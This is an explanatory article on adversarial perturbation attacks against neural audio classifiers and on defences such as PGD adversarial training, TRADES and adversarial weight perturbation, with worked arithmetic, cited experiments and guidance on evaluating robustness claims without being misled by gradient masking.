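# Adversarial training and noise-resilient embeddings as defences for audio classifiers

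## How audio classifiers are attacked and how a defence is tested

An audio classifier is a program that labels recordings. The label may name a speaker, a spoken command, a bird species or a sound such as a siren, or it may mark a voice as real or synthetic. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks and, like the networks that label images, they can be fooled by small changes to the input. Someone who knows how the network computes its answer can work out a change, often too faint for a listener to notice, that makes the answer wrong. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation and, unlike ordinary noise, is computed by an algorithm to cause an error.

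In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that picked the right speaker out of 251 in 94% of unperturbed test recordings (its clean accuracy). Under their strongest attack, the network got every recording wrong, although the perturbation was about 30 decibels quieter than the speech.

Adversarial training hardens a classifier against such attacks by generating perturbed recordings against the model while it is still learning and teaching it to label them correctly. Another approach is to look for features or embeddings that change little when something disturbs the audio. An embedding is the vector of numbers a network uses to represent a recording before it assigns a label. Both approaches are usually judged by robust accuracy, the share of test recordings that the classifier still labels correctly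 under a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends heavily on how good the attack was, and many published defences have looked strong only because their testers attacked them badly.

### From waveform to label

A one-second recording of someone saying "yes", sampled 16,000 times per second, is a list of 16,000 numbers between −1 and 1 that track the air pressure at the microphone. This list is the waveform, x.

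Most classifiers begin by turning the waveform into a mel spectrogram. A front end cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and 10 milliseconds apart, and a Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency in each window. The front end then adds neighbouring frequencies together into bands, narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones in rough imitation of human hearing, and takes the logarithm. With 64 bands, the recording is now a grid of 64 by about 100 numbers. A neural network, often of a design first built for images, reduces this grid to the embedding. The speaker network of Jati and colleagues had an embedding of only 32 numbers. A last layer computes one score (a logit) for each class, and the class with the highest score is the label. As a formula:

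f(x) = argmaxₖ (W · e(M(x)) + b)ₖ

M is the mel spectrogram, e is the embedding network, and W and b are the weights of the last layer. Some classifiers work directly on the waveform instead of M, as large pretrained speech models such as Wav2Vec2 do.

Every step in this chain, including the mel spectrogram, normally has a derivative. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives through a network, can therefore be used to calculate how much changing any one of the 16,000 samples would change the output. Developers use such derivatives to adjust the weights during training, but an attacker uses them to adjust the recording instead.

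An attacker who can submit a sound file can alter the waveform. Altering the spectrogram is simpler to compute, and several early studies of speaker recognition did so, but it assumes access to the system between the front end and the network. Many altered spectrograms also correspond to no real sound, because neighbouring windows share samples and so cannot vary independently. A newer method uses neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound into a compact code and decode it again. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that perturbs the code and then decodes the result into a waveform.

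Attacks are hardest when the sound is played in a room, because the perturbation has to survive the loudspeaker, the echo, the background noise and the microphone, but they can still work. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 78% on adversarial speech that smartphones had re-recorded from a loudspeaker. Most of the evidence on defences nevertheless comes from tests with digital changes to the waveform, which do not directly measure how well a defence works against sound from a loudspeaker.

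### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ y, where δ is the perturbation and y the true label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label t, so f(x + δ) = t. For example, an attack that makes a voice-login system accept a stranger as a particular customer is targeted, while one that only stops the system from recognising the customer is untargeted. Untargeted attacks are easier, so resisting them is a stricter test of a defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a model which resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones. The two goals are the same for a detector with only two labels, real and synthetic.

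A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can only send queries to the model or develop the attack on a substitute model. *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of attack on an undefended recogniser of spoken digits. A white-box attack of 100 steps cut its accuracy from 100% to 1%. FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs for many slightly different queries, reduced it to 21%.

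The substitute route works because perturbations computed against one network often work against another, which is called transfer. Jati and colleagues made adversarial recordings against a network with 4.4 million parameters and tested them on a different network with 219,000. The smaller network's accuracy fell from 98% to 8%. Recordings made against the smaller network reduced the larger one's accuracy from 87% to 36%. Public pretrained encoders have made good substitutes easy to find. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) presents an attack that sends no queries to the target model and computes everything on public versions of CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with text. Against Audio Flamingo 2, an audio model that shares no parameters with those versions, the attack produced the chosen label 18–19% of the time, even after outdoor playback and re-recording on an iPhone.

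*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends white-box tests, in which the attacker has the model's weights, even though few real attackers do. It cites a principle from cryptography that a defender should not count on keeping the design secret. A model that resists every white-box attack also resists every black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, but resisting black-box attacks does not show that a model resists white-box ones.

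### Computing the perturbation

Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model with weights θ gives the true label y a low probability. The attacker wants to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images, does so in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

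The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per sample. The attack uses only the sign of each number, moving every sample up or down by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny changes suffice. Suppose the classifier is a single weighted sum, w · x, with n samples and weights of average size m. Moving every sample by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of samples even though no sample moves by more than ε. For one second of audio (n = 16,000) and ε = 0.002, the shift is 0.002 × 16,000 × m, or 32m. If the signs of the changes were random and the weights were similar in size, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be εm√n, about 0.25m. The aligned perturbation therefore shifts the sum about 126 times as far as random noise of the same loudness.

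Real networks are only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The step size α is a fraction of ε; Jati and colleagues used ε/5. The projection Π brings the result back into the permitted budget after every step. If no sample may change by more than ε, Π clips each change to the range from −ε to ε. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker restarts it several times and keeps the best result. The undefended speaker network's accuracy was 25% under FGSM and 0% under 100 steps of PGD.

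In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack and the basis of adversarial training. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This has held up less well for PGD as it is usually run, with a fixed step size that may suit one model and fail on another. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoPGD, whose step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and halves whenever progress stalls.

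The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the true class still scores highest. Jati and colleagues found that one version of the attack needed only a very small perturbation, about 75 decibels weaker than the speech on average.

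### How large a perturbation the attacker may use

Without a limit the question is trivial, since an attacker could replace "yes" with a recording of "no". A test therefore fixes a perturbation budget. Two ways of measuring size are common:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any one sample of the waveform. The l2 norm is the square root of the perturbation's energy, which is the sum of the squared changes to all the samples.

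For sound, a third measure is more natural. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, proposed stating budgets as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and showed that this amounts to an l2 budget. The derivation is short. In decibels, the ratio is

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

Requiring the SNR to be at least S means that ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ must be at least 10^(S/20), and therefore

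‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−S/20)

At S = 30 dB, the factor is 10^(−1.5), or 0.032, so the perturbation may have 3.2% of the signal's norm. Energy is the square of the norm, so this is 0.1% of the signal's energy. At 20 dB, the perturbation may have 10% of the norm and 1% of the energy. A higher S means a quieter perturbation, which is easier to defend against.

Many audio papers instead let the attacker change each sample by up to 0.002. To compare the two, suppose every one of N samples changes by exactly 0.002. The perturbation's norm is then 0.002 · √N. A signal whose root-mean-square amplitude is r has norm r · √N. The √N cancels, leaving

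SNR = 20 · log₁₀(r / 0.002)

This equals 30 dB when r is about 0.063 (0.002 / 0.0316). Jati and colleagues measured roughly 30 dB for FGSM and PGD at this setting on their speech recordings. The same limit gives 20 dB on a quieter recording with r = 0.02, and 40 dB on a louder one with r = 0.2. So robust accuracies reported "at 0.002" in two papers may come from tests of quite different difficulty if one dataset is quieter than the other.

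Wu and colleagues limited their attacks either to 0.002 per sample or to an l2 norm of 0.253. The same arithmetic explains the second limit, since 0.002 × √16,000 is 0.253 for one second of audio at 16,000 samples. Both budgets allow the same total energy, but the l2 attacker may distribute it unevenly, and so can make every change the other attacker can, as well as others.

None of these metrics measures how audible a perturbation is. With a 30 dB budget on a one-second clip, an attacker can put the whole perturbation into 10 milliseconds, where it would be only 10 dB below the signal's average level. Jati and colleagues also scored their attacked recordings with PESQ, a telephone-industry formula for speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. At a limit of 0.0005 per sample, the recordings scored above 4, and PGD still reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

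### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat these attacks by hiding the gradient they follow, without making the classifier any safer. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a developer rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 0.0005 before classification. The rounded value changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Measured robust accuracy rises sharply. But rounding barely changes a perturbation of 0.002, so most recordings that fooled the classifier before will still fool it.

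Masking can also arise by accident. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual training loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found an image classifier whose gradients were zero almost everywhere for this reason. Dividing all its class scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made PGD work again and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

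Defensive distillation seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner broke it in every case they tried. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined nine defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on masking, and their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Their techniques for getting around masking are now standard. If an operation has no useful derivative, the attacker runs it normally in the forward direction but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker could simply ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

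Gradient masking leaves traces in a results table. A one-step attack should never beat a many-step attack, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Raising the perturbation budget should never raise accuracy, and an attack with an unlimited budget should succeed every time. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points to such a trace in Sabre, a defence whose original evaluation reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM.

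Sometimes a misleading result comes from the attack alone. Jati and colleagues found that their undefended speaker recognition network became more accurate as they gave FGSM a larger perturbation budget. The network cannot have become more robust, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. FGSM always uses its full budget in one jump, so the longer jumps most likely overshot.

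Passing all these checks does not prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network and concluded that the usual signs do not reveal every case of gradient masking.

### What makes a robustness figure credible

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound, because it reflects only the best attack tried, and a better one could lower it. How close the bound is to the true value depends on how much effort went into the attacks.

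The gradient has to be computed through the whole system, including the front end. This is straightforward for an ordinary mel spectrogram but can be difficult for defences that purify the input (process it before classification to remove a possible perturbation). Wu and colleagues computed exact gradients through a purifier based on a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from audio in stages. They gave the attacker the same knowledge of five simple defences, including smoothing, downsampling and low-pass filtering. None of the five kept more than 1% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD.

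The attack also needs enough steps. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained model scored 86% against 10 steps of PGD and 71% against 100, so stopping at 10 would have overstated the result by 15 points. The speaker network that Jati and colleagues trained adversarially dropped less, from 48% at 10 steps to 43% at 100. No single number of steps is right for every case, so Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number and checking that the result doesn't change.

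Step size and restarts matter just as much. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a defended image classifier that was reported to be 48% accurate under attack. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three random restarts lowered it to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a misclassified input and works back towards the original, fooled the classifier on the remaining inputs. Croce and Hein combined two versions of AutoPGD with two unrelated attacks and ran the set on more than 50 published image classifiers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

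The designer of an adaptive attack knows the defence and targets whatever it relies on. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. One of them, for speech recognition, flagged a recording as suspicious if the transcript of its first part did not match the start of the full transcript. Optimising the recording for both transcripts at once fooled the recogniser and the detector every time. The median change per sample rose only from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale (about 0.0013 to 0.0014 in the units used here). The defence's inventors had tried almost the same attack but could not get it to work.

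A fair adaptive test changes one thing at a time. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) describes a synthetic-voice detector trained with perturbations only in the 4 to 8 kHz band. The adaptive attack confined its perturbations to frequencies below 4 kHz. The detector's equal error rate (the error at the setting where it misses fakes as often as it rejects real voices) was 7.9% under this attack, against 3.8% under standard PGD. But the adaptive attack also had a larger perturbation budget (0.005 against 0.002), so it is unclear how much of the rise came from knowing the defence.

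Then there is the counting. If a tester runs several attacks, a recording should count as robust only when the classifier survives all of them on that recording. An attacker needs just one success, and is free to pick a different method for each file. Here is an invented example with five recordings:

| Recording | PGD | AutoPGD | Query attack | Survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
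| 2 | correct | wrong | correct | no |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | correct | no |
| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The strongest single attack leaves 60% of recordings correctly classified, but only 40% withstand every attack. This second figure, the per-example union in the last column, cannot exceed the lowest of the other columns, because a recording that withstands every attack is correct in all of them. It is lower whenever some recordings withstand the strongest attack but not another.

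Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, count this way, and their protocol meets most of the requirements above. They run four attacks, two of them designed around their own defence, with 50 steps and 2 restarts each at 30 dB, and take gradients through the entire system. They also checked, on their main model, that more steps and restarts no longer lowered the score. For speaker identification, the strongest single attack left 40.5% accuracy and the union of all four left 37.7%. Across their four tasks, this gap ranged from 1.0 to 2.8 points, which is modest but matters more when robust accuracy is lower.

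### The datasets

Researchers test these defences on a few public datasets. The datasets differ in loudness and clip length, so the same perturbation budget can give a different SNR in each.

- ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second clips of environmental sounds, such as rain, barking and chainsaws, in 50 classes.
- UrbanSound8K, or US8K, has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes of city sound, including sirens, drilling and street music.
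- Speech Commands consists of one-second recordings of single words such as "yes", "stop" and the digits; Wu and colleagues, who used only the digits, give its size as 85,511 training and 4,890 test recordings, plus 10,102 for validation.
- NSynth has about 306,000 four-second musical notes, with labels for instrument and pitch.
- LibriSpeech is about 1,000 hours of English read aloud for audiobooks, and the speaker experiments of Jati and colleagues used a 100-hour part of it with 251 speakers.
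- VoxCeleb contains the speech of celebrities in online videos, mostly interviews; its first release, VoxCeleb1, covers 1,251 people.
- BirdSet pairs more than 6,800 hours of training recordings, from nearly 10,000 bird species, with test recordings of whole soundscapes, where several birds may call at once. This builds in a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the audio a model learns from and the audio it meets in use.

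## Training on adversarial examples, step by step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training recordings small. Adversarial training replaces each recording's loss with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training recordings x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues put the problem in this min-max form. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. The attacker can leave the recording unchanged (δ = 0), so the inner maximum is never lower than the clean loss. A network that brought the objective close to zero would therefore also be accurate on clean audio. In practice the objective stays far above zero, and clean accuracy often suffers.

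Training uses an attack such as PGD to approximate the inner maximum, because nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network. If the attack is weak, the trained network resists only weak attacks.

### One training batch

For a batch of, say, 128 recordings, the training program does the following:

1. It holds the weights at their current values and runs PGD against them. With ε = 0.002 and a step of ε/5, every sample moves by 0.0004 at a time and can get from the middle of the budget to its edge in five steps.
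2. It runs the clean and the perturbed recordings through the network and mixes the two losses: (1 − w) · L(θ, x, y) + w · L(θ, x + δ, y).
3. It computes the derivative of the mixed loss with respect to the weights, treating δ as a constant, and changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. It throws the perturbations away and computes new ones for the next batch.

Treating δ as a constant is valid if δ is the single worst perturbation, because the derivative of the maximum loss then equals the derivative of the loss at that δ (Danskin's theorem). PGD only approximates this perturbation, so the update is approximate too.

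Suppose the network gives the right speaker a probability of 0.90 on the clean recording and 0.05 on the perturbed one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so the two losses are 0.11 and 3.00, and with w = 0.5 the mixed loss is 1.55. The size of the gradient on the true speaker's score is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.10 for the clean recording and 0.95 for the perturbed one, so even with equal weights the perturbed recording contributes a gradient more than nine times as large.

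The fourth step matters because a perturbation exploits particular weights, and once these have changed, it may no longer be close to the worst case. A network trained repeatedly on the same stored perturbations could learn to handle only those.

### One step or many

FGSM needs one gradient per batch, while PGD needs one for every step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM in 2014, and it remains attractive because it takes less compute. However, it risks what *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0% partway through training, even on the training data. The usual explanation is that the loss has become sharply curved around each recording. FGSM's single long step then misses points where the loss is high, but an attack with shorter steps can still find them. The training loss doesn't reveal this failure because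 it is measured only on the perturbations that FGSM produces.

In the image experiments of *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), classifiers trained with FGSM ended at 0% accuracy under attack, while those trained with ten steps of PGD ended at about 50%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), starting FGSM from a random point inside the budget delayed the collapse in accuracy from the 20th pass through the training images to the 70th. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, the random start helps because it makes the perturbations shorter on average, and FGSM's assumption that the loss rises in a straight line is more accurate over short distances. The collapse still returns at larger budgets. A developer can catch it by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping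 when that accuracy falls.

The limited evidence from audio fits this explanation. In *MixPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained speech recognisers on LibriSpeech, using FGSM for one and PGD for another. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the undefended recogniser got 75.6% of words wrong, the FGSM-trained one 40.5% and the PGD-trained one 41.0%, so FGSM training worked just as well. But their budget was 0.00004 per sample, 50 times smaller than the usual 0.002, which makes the perturbation about 34 dB quieter. The loss is probably close to linear over such a small range, so one step finds nearly the worst point. FGSM training failed completely at 0.002 in the speaker experiment described below, but that experiment also used a different task and network, so the budget may not be the whole reason.

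One-step training is still in use. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues chose it to save time, but it gave little protection against ten-step PGD attacks aimed at the classifier's output.

### Budget, mixing weight and where to perturb

The training budget sets the size of perturbation that the network learns to resist. A larger budget makes the inner problem harder and usually lowers clean accuracy. In audio, a fixed limit per sample means a lower SNR on quiet recordings, so the network faces harsher attacks on those recordings during training. Mousavi and colleagues avoid this by setting the budget as an SNR.

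A mixing weight of w = 0 gives ordinary training, while w = 1 trains the network only on perturbed recordings, which is the pure min-max objective. *DARD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, gives 0.5 as the usual value. Jati and colleagues also used 0.5, filling each batch with equal numbers of clean and perturbed recordings.

The program can perturb the waveform or the spectrogram. Perturbing the spectrogram avoids differentiating through the front end, but that is a small part of the computation in most networks. Perturbing the spectrogram also wastes training on spectrograms that no playable sound could produce.

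It may also miss inputs that the attacker can produce. Suppose a spectrogram cell in a pause between words is 60 dB below the level of the speech. A waveform perturbation that reaches 30 dB below the speech in that cell raises the cell's value by 30 dB, a very large change on the logarithmic scale of the network's input. A spectrogram budget that allows the same small change in every cell excludes this perturbation. Heinrich and colleagues, for example, trained with a limit of 0.1 standard deviations per cell. A classifier that is robust to spectrogram perturbations may therefore not be robust to perturbed sound files.

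### TRADES: penalising disagreement

The mixing weight is a crude way of balancing clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a simple identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of recordings that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to push them across. If a speaker recogniser mislabels 8% of clean recordings, and another 40% are correct but within the attacker's reach, its robust error is 48%. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

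min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the network's class probabilities for input x, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, usually as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards correct labels on clean audio. The second penalises changes in these probabilities when the input changes slightly, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The weight β (written as 1/λ by Zhang and colleagues) sets the balance between the two terms.

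In the training loop, PGD now maximises the disagreement D instead of the loss on the true label. It must also start from a slightly noisy copy of the recording, because at x itself the disagreement and its gradient are both zero, so PGD would never move. The second term doesn't use the label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled recordings, which are usually far more plentiful than labelled ones.

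Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight β on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only another 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by a further 5.3 points. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. The loss of clean accuracy depends a good deal on the task, and these figures do not carry over to audio.

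The same paper constructs a case where the trade-off is unavoidable. Points lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, and the label alternates from strip to strip. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. Real audio classes probably do not lie this close together, since a perturbation 30 dB below the speech does not make one speaker sound like another to a listener. If the closeness of classes were the only cause of the loss in clean accuracy, audio classifiers might avoid that loss.

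TRADES first looked much better than plain adversarial training. With β = 6, it kept 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% against 87.3%. A later comparison used the best version of each network from any point in training and tested it with Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. TRADES then kept 53.1% accuracy, against 52.6% for plain adversarial training. Much of the original lead probably came from when training stopped.

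### Adversarial weight perturbation

That later comparison comes from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which studies another weakness of adversarial training. A network can learn to resist attacks on its training examples but not on new ones. After 200 passes through the data, one of the paper's image classifiers withstood attack on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. In ordinary training the corresponding gap is usually under 10 points. Test robustness peaked around the 103rd pass, then declined while training robustness kept rising.

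They noticed that the gap grew as the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Their remedy is to disturb the weights during training as well as the input:

min over θ of max over v of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

The weight perturbation v must stay small relative to the weights in every layer l, with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖. The limit is relative because layers differ in scale, and because in many networks multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. With a fixed limit, the perturbation could change the outputs of the original and rescaled networks by different amounts, even though the two networks are equivalent.

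In each batch, the program computes the perturbed inputs as before. It then changes the weights by v, a single gradient step that raises the loss over the whole batch. The limit γ is typically 0.005, so no layer moves by more than half a per cent of its size. The program computes the weight update at these changed weights, subtracts v to restore the original weights, and applies the update to them. The trained network's loss stays low even if its weights shift somewhat.

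Weight perturbation gave moderate, consistent gains. Under the four-attack set, it raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.6% to 54.0% and that of TRADES from 53.1% to 56.2%. The clean accuracy of TRADES also rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.4%. The bigger practical benefit is that the developer no longer has to stop training at the right moment. On a dataset with 100 image classes, plain adversarial training fell from 27.2% at its best to 20.8% at the end, but with weight perturbation it fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect. All these results are for images. Heinrich and colleagues combine TRADES with weight perturbation in their bird-sound experiments, but they do not separate the effects of the two.

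### The speaker-recognition experiment of 2020

Jati and colleagues ran the early reference experiment for audio. They trained a small network, with eight convolutional layers and 219,000 parameters, on 90% of the recordings of each of 251 LibriSpeech speakers. They tested it on the other 10% and applied every attack to the waveform. They compared three defences with an undefended network. Two of the defences were forms of adversarial training, one using FGSM and the other using ten steps of PGD, both at a budget of 0.002.

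The third was Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how steeply the output can change as the input changes. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. The training loss gets an extra penalty wherever the network exceeds the chosen K:

penalty = max( 0, ‖log p(x) − log p(x + δ)‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂ − K )

The numerator adds up the changes in all the speakers' log-probabilities. To find a direction δ in which the output changes quickly, the program starts from a random direction and improves it with a gradient. Jati and colleagues did this once per batch. Like the second term of TRADES, the penalty needs no label, but it limits the steepness in only one direction and doesn't search for the worst point in the budget.

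The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The FGSM, PGD and l-infinity attacks used a budget of 0.002, the same as in training.

| Attack | No defence | FGSM training | Lipschitz regularisation | PGD training (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94 | 82 | 96 | 92 |
| FGSM | 25 | 20 | 44 | 73 |
| Carlini–Wagner, l-infinity | 2 | 9 | 10 | 58 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
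| Carlini–Wagner, l2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Only PGD training gave real protection, and it lowered clean accuracy by just 2 points. FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and left the network slightly weaker even against FGSM. A network with catastrophic overfitting normally does well against the one-step attack it trained on, so something else may have gone wrong too. Lipschitz regularisation raised clean accuracy by 2 points, possibly by reducing overfitting, as Jati and colleagues suggest. It gave little protection against PGD, despite reaching 44% accuracy under FGSM.

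The PGD-trained network did better against the l-infinity version of the Carlini–Wagner attack than against PGD, but that attack's perturbations were also about 30 dB quieter. Its accuracy against the l2 version was only 9%. Jati and colleagues think the cause may be that training limited the perturbation at each sample instead of its total energy. A simpler possible reason is that the l2 attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so it should eventually beat almost any classifier. For such an attack, the size of the perturbation needed is a better measure of robustness than accuracy.

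They also varied the strength of the attacks from 0.0005 to 0.005 per sample while keeping the training budget at 0.002. The PGD-trained network was the most accurate against every attack at every strength, followed by Lipschitz regularisation. At a budget of 0.002, its accuracy under PGD fell by about 3 points between 10 and 20 steps, and by only 2 more between 20 and 100. They suggest that 20 to 30 steps are enough to push the perturbation to the edge of the budget. But with a step size of ε/5, the perturbation can reach the edge in five steps, so the later steps are more likely searching along the edge for slightly stronger perturbations. The slow decline is reassuring, but restarts or an attack designed for this defence might have lowered accuracy further.

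This single experiment leaves much open. It used clean recordings of people reading audiobooks, and the network only had to choose among speakers it already knew, whereas a voice-login system has to compare voices it was not trained on. The network was also tiny by current standards. Wu, Xia and Wang cite work showing that a network needs more capacity to be robust than to be accurate on ordinary inputs, so a small network may make adversarial training look worse than it is.

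### Larger networks and other tasks

Mousavi and colleagues supply much of what was missing. They adversarially trained Wav2Vec2 Large, a model with roughly 300 million parameters, on four tasks: spotting keywords, recognising the intent of a spoken command, identifying the speakers of VoxCeleb1 and recognising four emotions. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured against all four of their attacks combined at 30 dB, close to the level in the 2020 experiment.

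| Task | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2 | 5.5 | 91.0 | 82.9 |
| Intent | 94.1 | 2.7 | 90.8 | 77.5 |
| Speaker | 87.6 | 0.5 | 82.1 | 53.0 |
| Emotion | 67.5 | 0.8 | 62.6 | 38.7 |

These results confirm the main finding of 2020 under a much stricter test. Accuracy is close to zero without a defence, and multi-step adversarial training restores much of the lost accuracy. Speaker recognition remains hard. Its accuracy is 53% here, against 43% in the earlier experiment, but the datasets and attacks differ too much to credit the whole improvement to the larger network. Keyword spotting stays above 80%, perhaps because it has far fewer classes to confuse.

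Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 to 5.5 points, compared with 2 points in 2020, and the true loss may be larger. The ordinary baseline trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged pretrained network, while adversarial training adjusted the whole network. A baseline that also adjusted the whole network would probably have had higher clean accuracy, which would have widened the gap. Heinrich and colleagues, however, saw clean accuracy rise with adversarial training when the test recordings differed from the training ones.

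Mousavi and colleagues did not test FGSM training or Lipschitz regularisation, so the evidence against using either for speaker recognition still comes from one small network and one dataset.

### Computing cost

Almost all the computation in training is in forward passes, which calculate the output from the input, and backward passes, which calculate the derivatives. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. Every PGD step also needs one of each, because the gradient has to be recomputed at each new point, so ten steps take ten pairs of passes. Updating the weights then takes another pair for the perturbed recordings and, if the loss is mixed, one more for the clean recordings. Each batch therefore needs eleven pairs, or twelve with a mixed loss, instead of one.

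| Method | Forward and backward pairs per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| FGSM training, perturbed recordings only | 2 |
| FGSM training, mixed loss | 3 |
| PGD training with 10 steps, perturbed recordings only | 11 |
| PGD training with 10 steps, mixed loss | 12 |
| TRADES with 10 steps | 12 |
| PGD training with 10 steps and weight perturbation, perturbed recordings only | 12 |

Based on the table, weight perturbation should increase training time by about 9%, because it adds one pair to eleven. Wu, Xia and Wang measured an increase of about 8%.

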